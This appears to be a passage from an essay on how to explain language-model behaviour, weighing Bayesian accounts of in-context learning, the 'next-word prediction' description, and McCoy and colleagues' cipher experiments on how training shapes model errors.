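Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) propose in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that the model uses the examples in a prompt to infer which task from pre-training they belong to. The example "2 → 4" fits doubling, squaring and adding two, but after "3 → 6" only doubling still fits. The persona account uses the same rule to weigh characters. The Bayesian account explains more naturally than gradient descent why a few examples in a prompt can have as much effect as hundreds in fine-tuning, since the model only has to identify a task it already learned in pre-training.

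As with gradient descent, the evidence is strongest for small networks. Xie and colleagues proved their result for an ideal predictor under particular assumptions about its training text, and tested it on small networks with artificial data. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof doesn't extend to arbitrary prompts in natural language. It also describes later experiments by Agarwal, Dalal and Misra in which small transformers came close to exact Bayesian answers calculated separately.

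The order of examples is a problem for this account too. When examples are independent, a Bayesian multiplies their probabilities, and the product is the same in any order. Statisticians call such data exchangeable. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) stresses that exchangeability is an assumption about the data, not the network. A supporter of the account could therefore reply that a language model should be sensitive to order, since order matters in most text. A test that rules out this reply needs data whose order plainly doesn't matter, such as coin flips.

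### Learning from invented coin flips

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property, a consequence of exact Bayesian prediction. Under this property, generating more data shouldn't change a learner's predictions on average. Suppose a model is given the results of some coin flips and predicts the probability that the next will be heads. If it instead generates several more flips first and then predicts the probability of heads, the average prediction over many repetitions should equal the original one.

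For example, suppose a Bayesian learner starts out thinking every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. After seeing one head, it gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. If the learner invents that flip using its own prediction, it gets heads 2/3 of the time, which raises the probability of heads on the following flip to 3/4, and tails 1/3 of the time, which lowers it to 1/2. The average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as before the invented flip. A learner who jumped to 80% after an invented head would average 70%, so its belief in heads would rise on average without another real flip.

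A drug company might stop a trial halfway and have a language model simulate the remaining patients. If the model fails the test, its conclusion about the drug may depend on how many patients it simulates, or in what order.

Falck and colleagues gave models including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the results of 50 coin flips and tested whether the flips they generated next were consistent with Bayesian prediction. Most models passed when they generated 25 more flips, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 departed from Bayesian predictions in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on made-up patient records in plain English.

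The failures on long sequences are the weakest evidence. If a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each flip, it will do so at least once in 22% of sequences of 25 flips and 63% of sequences of 100. Falck and colleagues relied mainly on shorter sequences for a similar reason. They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, which is fair if "Bayesian" means exactly Bayesian. But *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a Bayesian description can be useful even if a system only roughly fits it, and that the system's departures from the description are informative.

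### How far from Bayesian?

Supporters of the Bayesian account have since accepted the refutation and measured how much the departures from Bayesian prediction increase error. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, tested two Qwen2.5 models on coin flips. After 256 flips, the models' predictions (mixed with 1% pure guessing to avoid extreme values) had a log loss only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per flip higher than that of exact Bayesian predictions.

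These figures are only weak evidence for the Bayesian account, because with so many flips, predicting from the past frequency of heads would work about as well. The two approaches differ when data are scarce. After a single symbol from a set of four, past frequency gives that symbol a probability of 100%. Chlon and colleagues averaged the models' predictions over different orders and found them far closer to the Bayesian predictions than to past frequencies. But adding one to each count, which gives 40% to the symbol already seen and 20% to each of the others, fitted about equally well. That rule is exactly Bayesian for one choice of starting beliefs. So saying that the model counts symbols and leaves some probability for the others describes these results as well as saying that it performs Bayesian inference.

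An intervention supports the part about counting. Chlon and colleagues found activations in the smaller model that tracked the counts, and copied them from one prompt into another with different counts. This moved the second prompt's prediction about 85 to 88% of the way to the first prompt's, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

They also traced the order effects to the signals that mark each word's position in the prompt. When they restarted the numbering at each example, the variation between orders fell by a factor of about 21, but predictions became slightly worse. On a task where the first example determined the right answer, the same change made performance much worse. Sensitivity to order is therefore partly a useful ability that causes problems when the order is irrelevant. Supporters of the gradient descent explanation could make the same defence, but they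 would need similar measurements of how far a language model's answers, averaged over orders, are from those of gradient descent.

The defence has limits, because a user normally puts the examples in one order and gets one answer. Similarly, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) summarises the research as of October 2026 as showing that transformers trained for the purpose can approximate Bayesian inference, while general-purpose language models are sensitive to the order of the examples, weight evidence by its position, and are Bayesian only when averaged over different orders.

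Further training can change how a model responds to the order of examples in its prompt. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, then shuffled the earlier choices in the prompt 50 times. In an experiment where people picked the odd one out of three objects, the order of earlier choices carried no information, and shuffling them hardly changed the predictions. In another, each offer of money depended on the person's previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions.

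## Next-word prediction as an explanation

The claim that a language model "only predicts the next word" needs the same tests as the claim that it "performs Bayesian inference" or "plays a character", because a description that sounds more cautious can be just as empty or wrong.

### What is literally true

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. As *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains, the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps. For three tokens,

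*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = *P*(*x*₁) · *P*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) · *P*(*x*₃ | *x*₁, *x*₂)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any source of text. If we knew enough about a mathematician, we could write down the probability of each next word in their proofs in the same way. The formula describes the form of the output and does not limit the calculation that produces each word.

Models also learn to predict existing text in pre-training. This fact is more useful, because knowing how a system was trained may help us predict where it will go wrong. People who use the phrase to dismiss a result usually don't try to make such predictions. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) measured how the length and stated confidence of models' answers changed with a variable that the researchers controlled. It points out that no one could have predicted the pattern, or explained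 why three differently trained models would differ, just from knowing that a model predicts tokens. Used this way, "next-word prediction" explains about as little as saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to cause sleep.

The term "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which is mainly about the costs and risks of ever larger language models. The paper also claims that a model stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to how they tend to combine, and that it does so without any reference to meaning. We can test the first claim by giving a model tasks whose answers nobody has written before. The second is hard to test until someone specifies what a model that did refer to meaning would do differently. The paper's advice to document training data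 carefully is sensible whether or not either claim is true.

Calling a language model "autocomplete" compares it to the phone feature that suggests the next word. If the comparison holds, we should expect a model to write the familiar phrase when the right answer is unfamiliar.

### From the training task to a prediction

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) developed a more careful version of this expectation in *Embers of Autoregression*. ("Autoregression" is the technical term for next-word prediction.) They asked what problem a model is trained to solve, and left open how the network solves it. Biologists reason about animals in the same way. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds a year, has to find them again, so we could predict without examining its brain that it remembers places better than the scrub jay, which depends much less on stored seeds. Experiments confirmed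 this prediction.

The model's problem is to continue text from the Internet. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

*P*(input | output) · *P*(output)

In a task with only one right answer, the first factor should be zero for every wrong answer, so how common the right answer is as text shouldn't matter. But a network's estimates are never perfect. If it gives some wrong answers a small chance of fitting the input, the second factor favours the ones that are more likely as text.

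In the rot-13 cipher, for example, each letter moves 13 places along the alphabet, so "owl" becomes "bjy". Suppose a coded sentence about building a bridge ends in "their bjy". Using invented numbers, suppose the model assigns "bjy" a probability of 0.9 if the word is "owl" and 0.01 if it is "own", but rates "own" as 1,000 times as likely in that sentence. Multiplying the two factors for each word gives 0.9 for "owl" and 10 for "own", so the model puts 92% on "own", even though it decodes the letters fairly well.

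McCoy and colleagues drew three predictions from this reasoning. Models should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. They should also do better on tasks that are common in the training data, because more training examples make the first factor more accurate. The probability of the input should matter less, and mainly when a model needs to have seen that exact input in training, as with a person's birthday. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder for models, not that models can't do them.

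### Ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

To test the first prediction, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a less likely set by having another language model replace some of the words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and a very unlikely set by shuffling the words of those sentences ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). All three kinds look like gibberish in rot-13, and the researchers checked that they were about equally improbable as inputs. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the very unlikely ones, although a few lines of code would decode them all.

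Other tasks gave similar results for GPT-4:

| Task | Accuracy with likely answers | Accuracy with very unlikely answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

The mistakes are even better evidence than the scores. When the researchers changed a single word to make a sentence odd, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. GPT-4, for example, turned "a bridge of their owl" into "a bridge of their own", and "collaborate with otters" into "collaborate with others". A model that was simply bad at ciphers would have made more varied errors.

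The results also supported the second prediction. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. The size of the shift doesn't explain this pattern, but 1, 3 and 13 are the most common shifts in Internet text, partly because Julius Caesar used 3 and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. Sorting served as a control. GPT-4 put words in alphabetical order 80% of the time and in reverse order 32% of the time, and alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in a large sample of web text. With numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common, it scored 82% and 80%.

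The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), covers five models and eleven tasks. As expected, the probability of the input had little effect on most tasks but a large effect on the birthday task. Some results did not fit the expected pattern. Claude 3 decoded some rare cipher shifts well, and GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, the most common shift.

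These are impressive results for a theory that contains no mechanism. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* classes it as an analysis of the problem a system solves. The theory made definite predictions that could have failed, and it did better than the obvious rival explanation, that models do worse on more complex tasks. It is less clear that this success depends on next-word prediction in particular. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models text should be sensitive to how likely the wording is, and that any system that learns from statistics should be better at common tasks. Their account is also close to the plain baseline, but it adds an explanation of which way the errors should go when a prompt has only one right answer.

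An experiment supports the part about common tasks. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) added examples of an unusual task to the training data at several frequencies and trained models of different sizes. Larger models learned rare versions that smaller ones did not, so how common a task must be for a model to learn it depends on the model's size.

### Working step by step

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode single words one letter at a time. Its accuracy still ranged from 26% for nonsense such as "xcbrouw" to 70% for common words such as "mariner". When they replaced the letters with numbers, GPT-4 did the equivalent task almost perfectly, so it could carry out the necessary steps.

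Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, then rose again between 20 and 25. A shift of 25 is easy to undo by moving each letter forward by one, so we would expect this pattern from a system that works through the steps and sometimes slips. Accuracy also peaked at the well-known shift of 13. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the model was partly reasoning and partly relying on memory and on which answers were likely. The rise after 20 is a problem for the parrot comparison, because we would not expect a system that only recombines familiar text to do better on a shift of 25 than on one of 20.

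OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was a harder test because OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens on unlikely answers. The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared, but it returned when the tasks got harder, for example when all the words to be sorted began with "i". o1 was right 99.9% of the time on acronyms made from the second letters of words, but it needed far more tokens than for acronyms made from the first letters.

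In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, a later paper, Musawi and Lu (2025) had GPT-4o decode 25 texts of real words and 25 of nonsense words at each shift. At shifts of 3, 6 and 9, it decoded 100%, 80% and 68% of the real-word texts correctly, but only 28%, 40% and 32% of the nonsense texts. Musawi and Lu suspect that the model had memorised how some words look in code. That may be true at a shift of 3, which Caesar used, but few people use a shift of 9, so a pull towards likely text better explains the gap there. In *CipherBank* (2025), models made many errors on names, which, like nonsense words, are hard to guess from context.

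Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models random letters and asked which alphabet shift had produced them. Although no answer was better than any other, each model favoured some. One Gemma model strongly favoured a single shift, perhaps because Caesar used it, while a Llama model spread its answers more widely. We could have predicted that each model would favour some answers, but not that the models would differ in this way.

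It is an open question whether the strongest models of late 2026 still show these effects on ciphers. If they decode everything correctly, researchers will need to use harder ciphers or count reasoning tokens, as with o1, to detect any effect.

Another kind of error suggests that familiar patterns still mattered in early 2026. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) asked seven models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Six preferred walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. Hiding the distance moved all seven towards driving. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) also attributes the same mistake by Gemini and DeepSeek to the distance. "Walk" is the usual advice for short distances, so the autocomplete comparison fits. But every model favoured walking less for the car wash than for a coffee shop, so the purpose of the trip also had an effect.

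The error also depends on the prompt, which would not happen if it came from a fixed inability. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), instructions to reason in a set order raised one model's score from 0% to 85%. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100 with such instructions alone, but at most 30% of the time when they were part of a longer prompt.

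### From "harder" to "impossible"

Many people have argued that models can never do certain things because they only predict the next word. *Against LLM Reductionism* lists common conclusions of this kind, such as that models only perform parlour tricks, memorise by rote or learn shallow patterns. It accepts that these are often true but denies that they follow from how models are trained. For instance, small networks trained on certain kinds of addition have learned procedures that work for every case.

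One argument for a fixed limit wrongly assumes that a model can never repair a mistake. If that were true, and each token had a 0.1% chance of introducing a fatal mistake, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right only about once in 22,000 attempts. A model can't erase what it has written, which McCoy and colleagues list among the effects of its training, but it can write a correction. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that "But" and "Wait" were among the words where a model trained by reinforcement learning departed from the original model's choices. These words often introduce a correction.

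Results from late 2026 contradict the forecast that models would only recombine what people had written. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two assumptions that were standard in the theoretical computer science literature. One was that checking whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero takes about *n*² steps. The paper's method needs only about *n*^1.9992. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman then simplified and strengthened it.

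Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, also rose quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every part and the best models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A forecast in March that next-word predictors would stay near zero would have been wrong, though it would have looked safe at the time.

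These two results refute the inference from "it produces one token at a time" to "it can't discover anything new". Someone could reasonably reply that later training has made these systems more than next-word predictors, but then the forecast that they couldn't discover anything new applied only to models that developers had stopped improving. Neither result refutes McCoy and colleagues, who predicted only that some things would be harder than others. An unlikely theorem may still have taken more work than a likely one.

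### Training on outcomes

In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model's results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes o1's training as rewarding only the quality of the final answer, so the model's reasoning didn't have to resemble anything a person had written. A model trained this way still computes a probability for each possible next token, but these probabilities are no longer forecasts of existing text.

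*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) tested models on a simple task, telling whether a string of 50 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The training text mixed short answers with long answers that worked through the problem. Models trained with next-token prediction and then reinforcement learning did better than models trained with prediction alone.

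Suppose, for example, that in 5% of the text the writer works through the problem and is always right, while in the other 95% the writer guesses and is right half the time. A model that predicted this text perfectly would work through the problem 5% of the time. If developers then repeatedly collect the model's answers, keep the right ones and train it to imitate them, each round discards half of the guesses and none of the worked answers. The ratio of worked answers to guesses therefore doubles each round, rising from 5 to 95 at the start to 5,120 to 95 after ten rounds. By then the model works through the problem 98% of the time, instead of the 5% we would predict from the original text.

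A defender of the next-word description can point out that every round in this example was still next-word prediction, on text that the developers had selected. The worked answers also had to be in the original text for the model to learn from them. Evidence from larger models supports the defender. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), models that had seen examples of reasoning in pre-training kept an average lead of 18.57% after reinforcement learning. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics* found that an original model could nearly match a trained model's performance when given the first 20 tokens of its reasoning. Much of the ability may therefore already be there after pre-training, with later training making the model use it.

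But to predict which abilities a model will use, we need to know what its developers rewarded. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) trained three tiny models of the same design on an artificial language, one by prediction, one by feedback on whether its judgements were correct, and one by both. In its second layer, the model trained by both resembled the feedback model (a correlation of 0.54) more than the prediction model (0.27). The balance may be quite different in a large model, where prediction takes up much more of the training.

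McCoy and colleagues accept that a full account must include every kind of training. They attribute o1's better scores to its training in reasoning, and its remaining sensitivity to how likely a text is to its probable training in next-word prediction. Both explanations are plausible, but together they could fit almost any score. To make the account testable again, its supporters could take several versions of one model, trained with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning, and predict before testing them how much the gap in scores between likely and unlikely answers will shrink.
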